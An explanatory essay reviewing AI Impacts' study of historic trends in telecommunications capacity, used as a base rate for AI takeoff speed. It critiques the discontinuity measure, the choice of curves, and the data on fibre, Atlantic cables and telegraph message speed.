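# AI Impacts' study of historic trends in telecommunications performance

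## What AI Impacts asked and how it measures a jump

AI Impacts is a research group that collects evidence on the future of artificial intelligence. In February 2020 it published a short case study, *Historic trends in telecommunications performance*. Its researchers wanted to know whether the capacity of communication links had ever jumped far ahead of its past trend, particularly with the arrival of optical fibre, a thin glass strand that carries signals as light and that telephone companies began to use in the 1970s and 1980s. They concluded that there had probably been no such jump. They found none worth more than ten years of earlier progress on any of three measures of capacity, although fibre is 27 years ahead if one assumes plain exponential growth up to its arrival.

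### Why a dispute about AI leads to old cables

AI Impacts' study of cables bears on a disagreement about AI takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability or influence. Some people expect a sudden leap, while others expect AI to improve the way most technologies have, perhaps very fast, but along a curve that observers can follow.

The likelihood of a large leap in AI progress affects what is worth preparing for and what is worth researching. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person in every area) names two outcomes that arguably need such a leap: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, and a single moment of deployment that matters far more than the rest. If leaps are very unlikely, plans built around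 those outcomes are much less useful. Someone who expects a leap should study how to prepare for it and what warning there might be, while someone who expects smooth progress can usefully ask when the current trend will reach human level.

There are no past AI takeoffs to study, but other technologies can provide a base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) describes a plan to find out how common big jumps have been, use that as the baseline for AI, and then adjust it for whatever is special about AI. The researchers also wanted to learn where jumps tend to occur. Some people expect AI to leap because, for instance, they think progress in conceptual fields comes in bursts. The researchers can use the historical cases to check whether past jumps occurred where such reasons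 would predict them.

The project calls a jump a "discontinuity", meaning progress that arrives at least ten years earlier than the past trend predicted. The researchers measure its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. They call a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. Their standard example of a large one is the first nuclear weapons, which put explosives about seven thousand years ahead of the past trend in energy released per unit of weight.

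### Ninety suggestions and a bounty

AI Impacts opened the project's main page in February 2015 and last updated it substantially in April 2020. In August 2015, Katja Grace offered in *Introducing research bounties* (2015) to pay members of the public roughly $50 to $500 for each good example of abrupt technological progress. The ideal example would show more than twenty times the normal annual progress in less than a year, on a measure that covers a broad class of things. At that point the researchers had only two examples they considered good, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors (materials that lose all electrical resistance at temperatures well above the earlier records). *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015), an article in *Discover* magazine, described the offer and the ten-year and hundred-year thresholds that the project still uses. The bounty closed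 in November 2016.

Further suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora and from personal contacts. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt shapes and noted their subjects. All this produced about ninety candidates, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. About fifty of them remain unexamined or unfinished, often because nobody could find usable data. The researchers completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

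The researchers chose subjects and measures that looked likely to contain jumps and for which data were available. They excluded measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to one street after one household found a cheap shop. Because the trends are far from a random sample of technologies, AI Impacts treats the share that contain jumps as a loose upper bound on the share among similar trends. The negative finding for telecommunications is a little more informative than one for a technology nobody suspected, because somebody had nominated fibre as a likely jump.

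### The telecommunications study

AI Impacts dates the study to 7 February 2020. The nomination that prompted it concerned one metric, the bandwidth-distance product, which combines how much a link carries with how far it carries it. The researchers found data for three series:

- the bandwidth-distance product across all telecommunications technologies, 1840–2015
- the same product for optical fibre alone, 1975–2000
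- the total bandwidth of cables across the Atlantic, 1956–2018

AI Impacts extracted the first two data series from published charts with a tool that converts plotted points into numbers. They calculated the third themselves, mostly from figures in Wikipedia, because they wanted a series that more closely followed cables in actual use.

In January 2023 AI Impacts added a warning at the top of the page that it contains uncorrected errors, which probably do not affect the overall conclusion. AI Impacts did not identify the errors in the warning, and no public account of them appears to exist. In an update on the group's work a few weeks earlier, Stewart and Grace (2022) mentioned only "minor additions" to the wider project. AI Impacts (2023) also did not mention the errors in its newsletter for the first quarter of 2023, where it announced that all its research pages were now on a wiki. The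 wiki copy of the telecommunications study has the older text without the warning, so people who read it there will not learn of the errors.

This is a problem because a misread chart would matter differently from a wrong spreadsheet formula or footnote. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) wrote of the whole collection, "I have corrected enough errors that I can't imagine there aren't more," though she expected the broad outlines to survive. The individual figures on the telecommunications page, including the 27 years, therefore deserve less confidence than its general verdict.

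### Bit rate times distance

The bit rate of a link is the number of bits, the ones and zeros of digital data, that it carries each second. Bit rate alone is a misleading measure of capacity because it depends partly on how far the signal must travel before equipment called a repeater regenerates it. This distance is the repeater spacing. A signal weakens and its pulses spread out as it travels, and a faster stream becomes unreadable sooner because its pulses are packed closer together. Engineers can therefore raise the bit rate by putting the repeaters closer together.

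Suppose one link carries 100 million bits per second and needs a repeater every kilometre, while another carries 50 million and needs one every ten kilometres. Judged by bit rate, the first link is twice as good. Now build each of them along a 100-kilometre route. The first needs 99 repeaters between its ends and the second needs 9. Two of the slower links laid side by side would match the first link's total bit rate with 18 repeaters in place of 99. The bandwidth-distance product, which is bit rate multiplied by repeater spacing, reflects this:

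- first link: 100 million bit/s × 1 km = 100 million bit·km/s
- second link: 50 million bit/s × 10 km = 500 million bit·km/s

By this measure the second link is five times better. The numbers are invented, but engineers in the 1970s faced a similar choice. The first commercial fibre systems carried fewer bits per second than the best coaxial cable (copper wire inside a tubular metal shield) then in service, so they would have looked like a step backwards on bit rate alone. But their signals travelled about ten times as far between repeaters.

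The bandwidth-distance product is an imperfect measure because it depends partly on the speed at which a system's builders chose to run it. RP Photonics' *Bandwidth–distance Product*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of laser technology, explains that halving the distance doubles the possible bit rate in some links but not in others. In one common kind of fibre, where the different wavelengths in a pulse travel at slightly different speeds, doubling the bit rate can force engineers to cut the distance to a quarter. If such a link manages 10 billion bits per second over 80 kilometres, the same fibre would manage 20 billion over only 20 kilometres, which halves the product. A factor of two matters little over a history that spans many powers of ten, but it can matter more when measuring how far one new system surpassed the one just before it.

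AI Impacts used bandwidth alone for the Atlantic cables, reasoning that distance hardly varies because every cable crosses roughly the same stretch of water. That is reasonable, but the crossing fixes only a cable's total length, and the spacing of its repeaters could still change. The Atlantic series therefore measures a related but slightly different quantity from the other two series.

### The measuring rule

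To decide whether a new data point is a discontinuity, the researchers compare it with the trend that led up to it.

1. They choose the run of earlier data points that counts as the current trend.
2. They calculate the past rate of progress, r, from the two ends of that run: r = (last value − first value) / years between them.
3. They divide the new gain by that rate, (new value − last value) / r, which gives the number of years that the gain would have taken at the old pace.
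4. They subtract the years that actually passed between the last point and the new one. What is left is the size of the jump.

AI Impacts illustrates this with a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800, a gain of 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the development is a discontinuity of 95 years.

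Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage, and for these exponential trends the researchers use the logarithms of the values. The rate becomes r = (log of last value − log of first value) / years between them, and the size of the jump is (log of new value − log of last value) / r, again minus the years that passed. If a metric has been doubling every ten years and then quadruples in five, the new point represents two doublings, or 20 years of progress, so the discontinuity is 15 years.

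The rule does not count catching up as a discontinuity. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress at once, steps 3 and 4 cancel and the discontinuity is zero. The rule also requires larger jumps in faster-moving fields, because it measures discontinuities in years of progress at the old rate. A ten-year discontinuity takes one doubling beyond normal growth for a metric that doubles every decade, but ten doublings, or a factor of about a thousand, for one that doubles every year. A technology in a fast-moving field can therefore be an enormous practical advance and still fall well short of the threshold.

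### What the rule leaves to the researcher

The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the data. The researchers exclude the first two points in every series, because it takes at least two earlier points to establish a trend. They also exclude points where they suspect that earlier records are missing, though they occasionally use related data to work around a gap. For example, when they assessed the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, they had no long record of the world's largest ships, but they did have one for the Royal Navy's largest warships. They knew that shortly before the *Great Eastern*, the world's biggest ship had been only slightly bigger than those warships. The overall trend therefore could not have been much steeper than the naval one, and the *Great Eastern* was far ahead of the naval trend.

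The choice of where a trend starts can greatly change the result. Suppose the full record in the 600-unit example ran from 400 units in year 0 to 480 in year 80 and 600 in year 100, with the leap to 800 in year 105. Measured from year 0, the past rate is 2 units a year and the jump is 95 years. But growth had plainly picked up after year 80, and measured from there, the rate is 6 units a year and the jump is about 28 years. AI Impacts assumes a new era of growth has begun only after two surprisingly fast steps in a row. This convention is sensible, but it tends to make the first leap in a burst of progress look bigger than the later ones. An unusually high or low reading at either end of the chosen run also directly affects the result, because the rate is calculated from those two points alone rather than from a line fitted through all of them.

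A series can also be so sparse or irregular that a ten-year departure from it is unsurprising. Grace therefore judged whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from a well-established trend, and called those that passed "robust" discontinuities. She used no statistical test, but required a bigger jump where the trend was vaguer. Fewer than a quarter of the discontinuities the formula found were robust.

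The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the assumed trend. For the same invented record, measured from year 0, an exponential trend gives a jump of about 66 years, compared with 95 for a straight line. AI Impacts' researchers assume that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. They lean towards exponential when in doubt, and they generally don't look for curves that fit better. They made an exception in the telecommunications study for the long series that begins in 1840, where they settled on a double exponential trend, in which the yearly growth factor keeps rising. Their finding that fibre was no discontinuity on that series depends on this choice.

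## Did optical fibre break the long-run trend?

AI Impacts took the longest of its three series, which covers all telecommunications technologies since 1840, from a single chart published in 2016 by Govind Agrawal, a specialist in fibre optics. On the chart, the bandwidth-distance product rises by a factor of 10^18 in roughly 180 years. At a constant rate, that would be growth of about 26 per cent a year, or a doubling every three years. The actual rate varied greatly, and whether fibre broke the trend depends on how one describes that variation.

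### From telegraph wires to glass

The electric telegraph of the 1830s and 1840s carried a few bits per second. The telephone of 1876 sent the voice as a continuously varying current, so it had no bit rate, though a digital telephone call takes 64,000 bits per second. Coaxial cable entered service around 1940, and the first link carried 300 calls or one television channel. Its losses rose quickly at high frequencies, which limited how much it could carry. Microwave radio, in service from 1948, generally needed fewer repeaters, but its bit rate peaked near 100 million bits per second. The best coaxial system, from 1975, reached 274 million but needed a repeater roughly every kilometre.

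Glass fibres already existed in the 1960s, and doctors used them to look inside the stomach. Telephone engineers mostly ignored them, because only a tenth of the light survived a trip of a few metres. In 1966 Charles Kao, who later received half of a Nobel Prize for his work on fibres, proposed that removing the impurities from silica glass would cut the losses drastically. Engineers express such losses in decibels (dB) per kilometre, where every 10 dB leaves a tenth of the light. Progress after Kao's proposal was fast:

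| Year | Who made the fibre | Loss per km | Light left after 1 km | Distance at which a tenth is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Corning, an American glassmaker | just under 20 dB | 1% | 0.5 km |
| 1972 | Corning | 4 dB | 40% | 2.5 km |
| 1979 | a Japanese group | about 0.2 dB | 95% | 50 km |

The 1979 fibre was close to the physical minimum for signal loss, because even pure glass scatters a little light. Modern fibres lose hardly any less.

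Fibre also needed a small, efficient light source, and in 1970 two groups demonstrated semiconductor lasers that ran continuously at room temperature. Telephone companies held field trials in Chicago, California and England in 1977, and commercial systems followed in 1980. These first systems carried 45 million bits per second, at a wavelength where the glass still lost about 3 dB per kilometre. After 10 kilometres only about a thousandth of the light remained, so a repeater had to regenerate the signal.

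The glass in optical fibre improved much more abruptly than the telephone network did. The distance in the last column grew a hundredfold between 1970 and 1979, but most of that improvement happened in laboratories. Telephone companies had little reason to install fibre until it could at least match copper, so it probably entered the record at close to the performance of the cables it replaced.

### Two curves and a bend

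Agrawal's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a straight line on it means exponential growth. Fibre arrived 27 years ahead of the line extended from earlier systems. AI Impacts puts growth around the time of coaxial cable at about 11 per cent a year, a rate that would multiply performance by about 17 over 27 years. The next two or three advances on the chart, depending on whether the data are split into several trends, were also at least ten years early.

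The researchers then tried a double exponential. On an ordinary exponential trend, the logarithm of the metric rises by the same amount each year, whereas on a double exponential trend it rises by the same percentage. For example, a quantity that goes from 100 to 10,000 to 100 million in equal periods has base-10 logarithms of 2, 4 and 8. It grows by a factor of 100 in the first period and 10,000 in the second, so anyone extrapolating the trend would expect an even larger factor in the third.

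When the researchers plotted the logarithm of Agrawal's data on a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line, as expected for a double exponential. No system was more than ten years ahead of that curve. They thought the double exponential fit the data better and concluded that the series contains no discontinuities.

Agrawal himself sees two straight lines that meet around 1977, the second much steeper. Others in his field have read the chart the same way. Stephen Fantone reprinted it in *Reflecting on 50 Years of Fiber Optics* with a caption saying that the growth rate "soared" once companies deployed fibre. A rough calculation shows how sharp the bend is. If the product grew by 11 per cent a year from 1840 to 1977, it rose by a factor of about 1.6 million. To reach the full 10^18-fold increase, it then had to double about every year for the remaining 38 years.

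A bend this sharp can produce "discontinuities" even if no single system is ahead of the new trend. At 11 per cent a year, one doubling takes 6.6 years. A system that appears two years after the last one and falls exactly on the steeper line represents two doublings, or 13 years of progress at the old rate. It is therefore 11 years early, which is enough to count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts is slow to accept a new growth rate, so the first few systems after a bend will tend to qualify too. This probably explains much of the run of early arrivals after fibre on the exponential reading.

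### How far to trust the double exponential

The double exponential is an exception to AI Impacts' usual practice and needs some defence, part of which comes from outside the project. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six long series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject the exponential hypothesis at statistically significant levels for all six, including bandwidth, which supports AI Impacts' view that communication has sped up faster than exponentially.

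But many curves grow faster than an exponential. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of 800 years of small arms, lists two gentler candidates alongside the double exponential: in one the logarithm rises with the square of time, and in the other with the cube. Evidence against a plain exponential does not show which of these is right, and each would predict a different arrival date for fibre.

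*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a long line of studies, starting with Gordon Moore's 1965 paper on computer chips, to support the view that individual technologies improve exponentially over the long run, each at its own constant rate. This can still be reconciled with Nagy and colleagues' double exponential, because Agrawal's chart combines several technologies. If each new technology improves faster than the one before, the overall trend accelerates even though each technology improves exponentially. In that case the double exponential is a decent summary of how telegraph, telephone, cable and fibre happened to succeed one another, but it gives little reason to expect the next replacement on any particular date.

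AI Impacts also justified the curve with hindsight, using a line through the complete series, which includes nearly forty years of fibre. An engineer in 1975 had data only from the telegraph, the telephone, coaxial cable and microwaves, and could hardly have told a double exponential from an exponential with so few points. Probably no one could have used this trend to predict fibre.

The fit also depends on the unit of measurement, which a description of history should not do. In the earlier example, the values 10^2, 10^4 and 10^8 have logarithms that double at each step. In a unit ten times smaller, each logarithm rises by 1, giving 3, 5 and 9, which do not grow by a constant factor. Somebody who knew only the first two values would forecast the third perfectly in the original unit. In the smaller unit, the same method gives a logarithm of 8.33, and the true value is nearly five times higher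 than the forecast. An ordinary exponential trend does not have this problem, because changing the unit adds the same amount to every logarithm and leaves the slope unchanged.

In the telecommunications series, the choice of unit would matter most for the early records. Suppose a telegraph carried 3 bits per second over 10 kilometres. Its product is 30 bit·km/s, which has a logarithm of about 1.5. In bit-metres per second the logarithm is 4.5, three times as large. For a modern system, the same change of unit might raise the logarithm from, say, 18 to 21, an increase of a sixth. The slope of the fitted line and the expected date of fibre therefore depend partly on whether distance is measured in kilometres or metres.

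There is an easy repair. The double exponential in *Discovering a Regularity* has an additional constant:

log of the metric = θ₁ + exp(θ₂ + θ₃ × time)

Changing the unit alters only θ₁. AI Impacts' straight line in effect fixes θ₁ at zero, and the researchers report no fit that includes θ₁ or uses another unit. The effect may well be small. In the invented example, the third value is early by about 15 per cent of a period, or six years if each period lasts forty years. That is still more than half of the ten-year threshold.

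### The same choice with ships

Other cases depend just as much on the choice of curve. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere's search for jumps, conducted independently of AI Impacts, examined how long it takes to travel around the Earth. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of a linear trend in travel time and 27.5 years ahead of a trend in its logarithm. Sempere concluded that "whether any point is a discontinuity depends on which model we use". He also noticed that the linear trend would eventually have predicted negative travel times, so a curve that removes a jump can still be a poor model.

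Warships are a more awkward comparison for the telecommunications study, because AI Impacts faced the same choice there and made it differently. *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) covers the Royal Navy's largest ships from 1637 to 1876. The researchers used a linear trend followed by an exponential one, and found eleven discontinuities in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and six in displacement, the weight of the ship. The biggest was HMS *Warrior* of 1860, one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls, whose tonnage was 77 years ahead of the trend.

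Then they noticed that one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a roughly straight line over time. This makes the tonnage itself a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever faster and reaches infinity on a definite date, in this case about 1869. Against this curve, none of the naval ships was more than ten years early on either measure. However, a ship cannot be further ahead of the curve than the number of years left before that date, so *Warrior*, nine years early in 1860, was about as far ahead as it could be. For the same reason, the *Great Eastern*, the giant civilian steamship, drops from roughly 400 years ahead to 11 or 13.

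The project still counted the naval jumps among its 88 discontinuities, and Grace kept the *Great Eastern* in her list of large robust ones. She counted eight jumps in displacement, while the ship study has six. With eleven in tonnage and two for the *Great Eastern*, ship size accounts for 21 of the 88.

Treating the two cases differently is defensible. A curve that predicts infinitely large ships by 1869 is a poor guide to shipbuilding, and AI Impacts admitted that it had no explanation for why ships would follow one. Faster-than-exponential growth in information technology has independent support, and a double exponential never reaches infinity on a particular date. Even so, comparing cases requires one rule for all of them. If AI Impacts had kept to its default curves, telecommunications would have lost its clean result and joined the 20 trends out of 38 in which the researchers found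 a discontinuity of at least ten years. If they had always used the best fit, the naval trends would have dropped out of that group. Neither rule would have changed the overall share of trends with discontinuities much.

### The cables missing from the chart

AI Impacts has a second argument about fibre that doesn't need the double exponential, and it is the better of the two. Each point on Agrawal's chart stands for a broad type of system, and he left out the improvements within each type. The researchers' impression was that there were better coaxial cables than the chart includes, and worse fibres. Their footnotes contain the figures for a direct comparison:

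- best coaxial cable (1975): 274 million bit/s × 1 km = 274 million bit·km/s
- first commercial fibre (1980): 45 million bit/s × 10 km = 450 million bit·km/s

Fibre was better by a factor of about 1.6, which is less than five years of progress at 11 per cent a year. AI Impacts allows for a factor of two and equates it with about six years, although doubling at that rate takes 6.6. The measuring rule requires subtracting the five years between the two systems, but neither figure includes this correction. After the correction, fibre was almost exactly on trend.

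There is a catch. If fibre was 17 times above the old trend but only 1.6 times better than the 1975 cable, then the cable must have been far above the old trend as well. Adding it to the chart would take the jump away from fibre and hand it to copper, unless earlier coaxial systems had already closed the gap. Figures from the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, offer a partial check. *The Bell System Technical Journal* (1969) lists three generations of coaxial system by the number of telephone calls they carried. Multiplying calls by repeater spacing gives a rough equivalent of the bandwidth-distance product, and one can work out the same figure for fibre:

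| System | In service | Calls | Repeater spacing | Calls × km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-1 coaxial | 1941 | 600 | 8 miles (12.9 km) | 7,700 |
| L-3 coaxial | 1953 | 1,860 | 4 miles (6.4 km) | 12,000 |
| L-4 coaxial | 1967 | 3,600 | 2 miles (3.2 km) | 11,600 |
| First commercial fibre | 1980 | nearly 700 | 10 km | just under 7,000 |

Counted this way, the first fibre systems were slightly worse than the coaxial system of 1941, so any leap had come decades earlier, with copper. This comparison is rough, because the older cables carried calls as analogue signals and a call is not a fixed number of bits. But plotting an analogue cable on a chart of bits per second also requires choosing a conversion, and fibre's apparent lead over coaxial cable depends on that choice.

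The Bell figures also cast doubt on the conversion into years. Between 1941 and 1967 engineers increased the number of calls sixfold, but they had to put the repeaters four times closer together, so the product of calls and repeater spacing rose by only half. (The L-1 originally carried 480 calls with repeaters every 5.5 miles, according to *L5 Coaxial-Carrier Transmission System* (1974), and from that lower start the rise is 2.7-fold.) Growth of 11 per cent a year would have produced a fifteenfold rise over the same period. On Agrawal's chart, much of the growth before fibre seems to have come from one technology replacing another. At the coaxial systems' own pace, about 1.6 per cent a year, a factor of two would represent more than forty years of progress, compared with AI Impacts' figure of six. The factor is more reliable than the number of years. Fibre arrived at about the level of existing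 cables, perhaps a little above or below it.

The next two or three advances remain discontinuities against the old 11 per cent trend. The comparison covers only one copper cable and one early fibre system, and the later points on the chart are all fibre systems many times better than either. Agrawal presumably left out intermediate fibre systems too, but AI Impacts gives no pair of figures for them as it does for 1975 and 1980. The advances stop being discontinuities only if one accepts the double exponential, which depends on hindsight and on the unit, or agrees with Agrawal that a new and much faster exponential trend began around 1977.

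## Fibre records, Atlantic cables and the speed of a message

After telephone companies adopted fibre, its capacity grew far faster than copper's ever had. AI Impacts looked for jumps within this faster growth in two shorter series, one of laboratory records and one of working cables across the Atlantic. The researchers found no jump of more than ten years' progress in either, but they found jumps of over a thousand years' progress in a different measure, the speed of a short message.

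### Laboratory records from 1975 to 2000

The figures for fibre alone come from another of Agrawal's charts, on which he plotted the bandwidth-distance product of record-setting experiments. The product roughly doubled every year. Progress came in waves, because each generation of equipment improved quickly and then levelled off until engineers changed something basic:

- The earliest systems used light with a wavelength of about 850 nanometres.
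- In the early 1980s engineers moved to 1,300 nanometres, where glass absorbs less of the light and pulses spread out least.
- They then moved to 1,550 nanometres, where losses are lowest, once they had found ways to control the spreading.
- Around 1990 they added optical amplifiers, which strengthen the light without first turning it into an electrical signal, and began sending many wavelengths through one fibre at once.

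Three experiments that Agrawal describes give an idea of the size of the steps:

| Year | Bit rate | Distance | Product (billion bit·km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 2 billion bit/s | 44 km | 88 |
| 1985 | 4 billion bit/s | 100 km | 400 |
| 1991 | 5 billion bit/s | 14,300 km | 71,500 |

From 1981 to 1985 the product grew 4.5-fold, whereas doubling every year would have made it grow 16-fold. Over the next six years it grew about 180-fold, compared with an expected 64-fold, mostly because amplifiers let the light travel much further. That put the 1991 experiment about a year and a half ahead of a yearly doubling. Sending many wavelengths at once then raised the capacity of a single fibre 400-fold in the six years to 1996. This amounts to less than three years of extra progress, though Agrawal calls the technology disruptive.

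AI Impacts fitted a single exponential to the chart and found no discontinuities. The researchers were unlikely to find one, because the record doubled every year, and a jump ten years ahead of that trend would require an increase by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000. At the coaxial era's growth of 11 per cent a year, a factor of 2.8 would have been enough. Even a hundredfold increase in the fibre record would have been only 6.6 years ahead of the trend. The chart covers 25 years, so a ten-year jump would take up two fifths of its height.

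The same objection to calendar years applies to most recent technologies, which also improve fast. One could instead count doublings, or compare each jump with the general pace of technology at the time. The researchers tabulated other measures of size, such as the multiple over the previous record, but only for developments that had passed the ten-year test.

Measuring jumps in years is still useful, because someone preparing for a new technology wants to know how much preparation time they would lose to a surprise. Even so, the absence of a ten-year jump in fibre is weak evidence that fibre improved smoothly. The small size of its largest leads is more informative, since even the best generations of fibre were only a few years ahead of the trend.

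### Cables across the Atlantic

For the Atlantic cables, the researchers again fitted a single exponential and found no discontinuities. The table below reworks the later part of the series using published design capacities and extends it to 2026. The last column applies the measuring rule to each cable. The trend starts from TAT-1, the first transatlantic telephone cable, which carried 36 calls, counted here at 64,000 bits per second each.

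| Year | Cable | Capacity (billion bit/s) | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | TAT-10 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 1994 | CANTAT-3 | 5 | 7 |
| 1996 | TAT-12/13 | 30 | 7 |
| 1998 | AC-1 | 120 | 4 |
| 2000 | AC-2 | 640 | 4 |
| 2001 | TGN Atlantic | 5,120 | 6 |
| 2016 | AEConnect | 40,000 | 9 behind |
| 2018 | MAREA | 160,000 | 3 |
| 2020 | Dunant | 250,000 | 0 |
| 2022 | Grace Hopper | 352,000 | 1 behind |
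| 2026 | Nuvem | 384,000 | 4 behind |

No Atlantic cable was ten years ahead of the previous trend, which agrees with AI Impacts' result. Even TAT-8, the first fibre cable across the Atlantic, was not ahead. It opened in 1988 with room for 40,000 calls, ten times as many as the copper cable of 1976. At the rate copper cables had been improving, a tenfold increase would have taken about ten years, and this one took twelve. On one reading of the longer series, fibre was 27 years ahead of the trend, but the Atlantic cables show no such lead.

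Cable capacity rose about 170-fold between 1996 and 2001, which would have taken nearly 22 years at the earlier pace. If TGN Atlantic had made that rise in a single step, it would have been a discontinuity of about 17 years. It doesn't count as one because companies laid two other record-breaking cables, AC-1 and AC-2, in between, and each of the three was only four to six years ahead of a trend that earlier cables had already steepened. A rule that compares each record with the one before it is good at finding single jumps, but it can miss a rapid rise made in several steps.

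AI Impacts guessed that heavy investment during the dot-com boom caused both the burst and the 15 years of stagnation that followed. It cites a 2004 paper by Christiaan Hogendorn that describes a rush of new firms into long-distance networks, followed by a collapse in spending and talk of a "fiber glut". Money probably explains the stagnation better than it explains the burst. Systems that could carry a trillion bits per second were on sale after the crash, but nobody bought them, while laboratories kept setting records. The boom paid for the cables, but new technology made them so much better. During the burst, capacity across the Atlantic doubled about every eight months, the same pace that sending many wavelengths at once had already produced in the laboratory.

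The stagnation also comes partly from counting only new cables at their original ratings, which leaves out later upgrades. Operators can increase an old cable's capacity by attaching better equipment to its ends, without replacing the fibre on the seabed. Hibernia Atlantic opened in 2001 at 320 billion bits per second, and its owners eventually raised it to more than 10 trillion.

### Both capacity series in 2026

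The finding still holds for the Atlantic. Marine Technology News' *New Google Transatlantic Cable Connects Portugal with the US* (2026) describes Nuvem, which runs about 7,000 kilometres from South Carolina to Portugal and has 16 pairs of fibres. Its design capacity is only 9 per cent above that of Grace Hopper, which is four years older. Nuvem may not have the highest capacity of any Atlantic cable, but to be ten years ahead of the trend in 2026, a cable would need to carry around 19,000 trillion bits per second, fifty times as much as Nuvem.

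Growth in capacity has slowed most for individual fibres. A pair of fibres in TGN Atlantic carried 640 billion bits per second in 2001. A pair in Nuvem carries 24 trillion, a gain of less than fortyfold in 25 years, or one doubling about every five years.

Laboratory progress has slowed too. *Researchers send 100 Tb/s of data over 2,000 km* (2026), a March announcement from the Optical Fiber Communication Conference (OFC), reports that a Japanese team sent more than 100 trillion bits per second through a single fibre over that distance, a first for long-haul transmission of this kind. The team used 92 wavelengths, each carrying over a trillion bits per second. Multiplying the data rate by the distance gives 200 million billion bit·km/s, about 2,800 times the figure for the 1991 experiment. That is one doubling every three years, compared with one every year under the old trend. The slowdown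 would still be obvious if another experiment had done ten times better.

Stronger signals distort as they pass through glass, so engineers can't raise capacity indefinitely by turning up the power. An estimate based on the usual band of wavelengths puts the ceiling for an ordinary fibre at about 200 trillion bits per second. Engineers have responded by using more wavelengths, more fibres in each cable and several light-carrying cores in each fibre. In 2012 a 12-core fibre carried 1,000 trillion bits per second, though only over 52 kilometres. The records after 2000 are too few to make a proper series, but they suggest slower growth and show no sign of a leap.

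### The telegraph's two leaps

A merchant with a single price to report cares more about how soon it arrives than about the link's capacity. *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, by AI Impacts, tracks the average speed at which the fastest working system could get a 140-character message across the ocean. The researchers acknowledge that this length is somewhat arbitrary, but they had to choose one because a slow telegraph takes longer to send a longer text. Their data cover 1492–93 and 1841–1928 and show three discontinuities, each equal to more than a thousand years of progress at past rates. These are Columbus's second voyage, which has almost no earlier trend to compare it with, and the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866.

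Until 1858 every message went by ship. The fastest crossing averaged 10.98 knots in 1841 and 14.15 knots in 1856. The researchers credit the first cable with about 455 knots, which is the length of the route divided by the time needed to get the whole message through. On a linear trend the jump works out as follows:

- past rate: (14.15 − 10.98) / 15 years = 0.211 knots a year
- gain: 455 − 14 = 441 knots
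- years of progress: 441 / 0.211 = about 2,085

The published study's figure of 2,085 years does not subtract the two years that had passed since the last ship record. On an exponential trend, ships had been getting faster by about 1.7 per cent a year. A 32-fold improvement at that rate takes about 205 years, so subtracting the two years gives a discontinuity of about 203 years. The researchers leaned towards the linear trend and gave the exponential one a weight of 35 per cent.

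The speed of the cable is itself uncertain. AI Impacts cites a message from Queen Victoria that took more than sixteen hours to send. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast*, a post on an economics blog, gives its length as 98 words but adds that President Buchanan's reply of 149 words took only 10 hours. By another account, the Queen's message itself arrived in 67 minutes, and the 16 hours were for a confirmation copy sent back to Ireland. The choice matters enormously for the linear result and much less for the exponential one:

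| Assumed sending rate | Speed of a short message | Jump, linear trend | Jump, exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 words in 16 hours | 455 knots | 2,083 years | 203 years |
| 149 words in 10 hours | about 1,100 knots | about 5,200 years | about 260 years |
| 98 words in 67 minutes | about 6,500 knots | about 31,000 years | about 360 years |

Every entry is well above 100 years, so the 1858 cable was a large discontinuity whichever rate and trend is used, but the number 2,085 deserves little weight.

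At the slowest rate, the cable delivered short texts much sooner than a ship could, but long ones later. It sent 98 words in 16 hours, or about six words an hour, so a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, as Grace pointed out. The cable could also carry far less text in total. A steamer that took ten days to deliver a thousand letters of 200 words each would have carried over 800 words an hour, more than a hundred times the cable's rate.

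The 1858 cable failed within weeks, and ships were again the fastest option until 1866. The cable laid that year could carry about eight words a minute, and the researchers estimate its speed at about 35,000 knots. They calculate a discontinuity of 1,335 years against a linear trend that already includes the jump of 1858. The discontinuity almost disappears against an exponential trend through the same points. Speed rose from 11 knots in 1841 to 455 in 1858, or about 25 per cent a year, and at that rate the 1866 cable was only about 12 years early. This is an odd standard, since it treats one extraordinary jump as the normal pace. If the short-lived first cable is ignored and the second is compared with the ships it replaced, the exponential trend gives a discontinuity of about 450 years.

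Unlike the laboratory records, the 1866 cable had effects that economists have measured. According to Conversable Economist, research by Claudia Steinwender, an economist at MIT, found that the average difference in cotton prices between New York and Liverpool fell by more than a third right after the cable opened, and average daily exports rose by 37 per cent. Traders needed only a few words about prices, so the speed of a short message was the right measure for them.

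### Why the ocean produced a jump

In 1794, a French semaphore telegraph linked Paris and Lille, 200 kilometres apart, through a chain of towers whose operators copied visual signals from one to the next. Operators had used the electric telegraph on land since the 1840s, and a telegraph cable crossed the English Channel in 1850. None of this affected the transatlantic record, which includes only systems that can cross the whole ocean. When the telegraph did so in 1858, decades of improvement on land entered the record at once. AI Impacts expected a jump to be more likely because the measure excluded technologies that worked only on land or over short distances.

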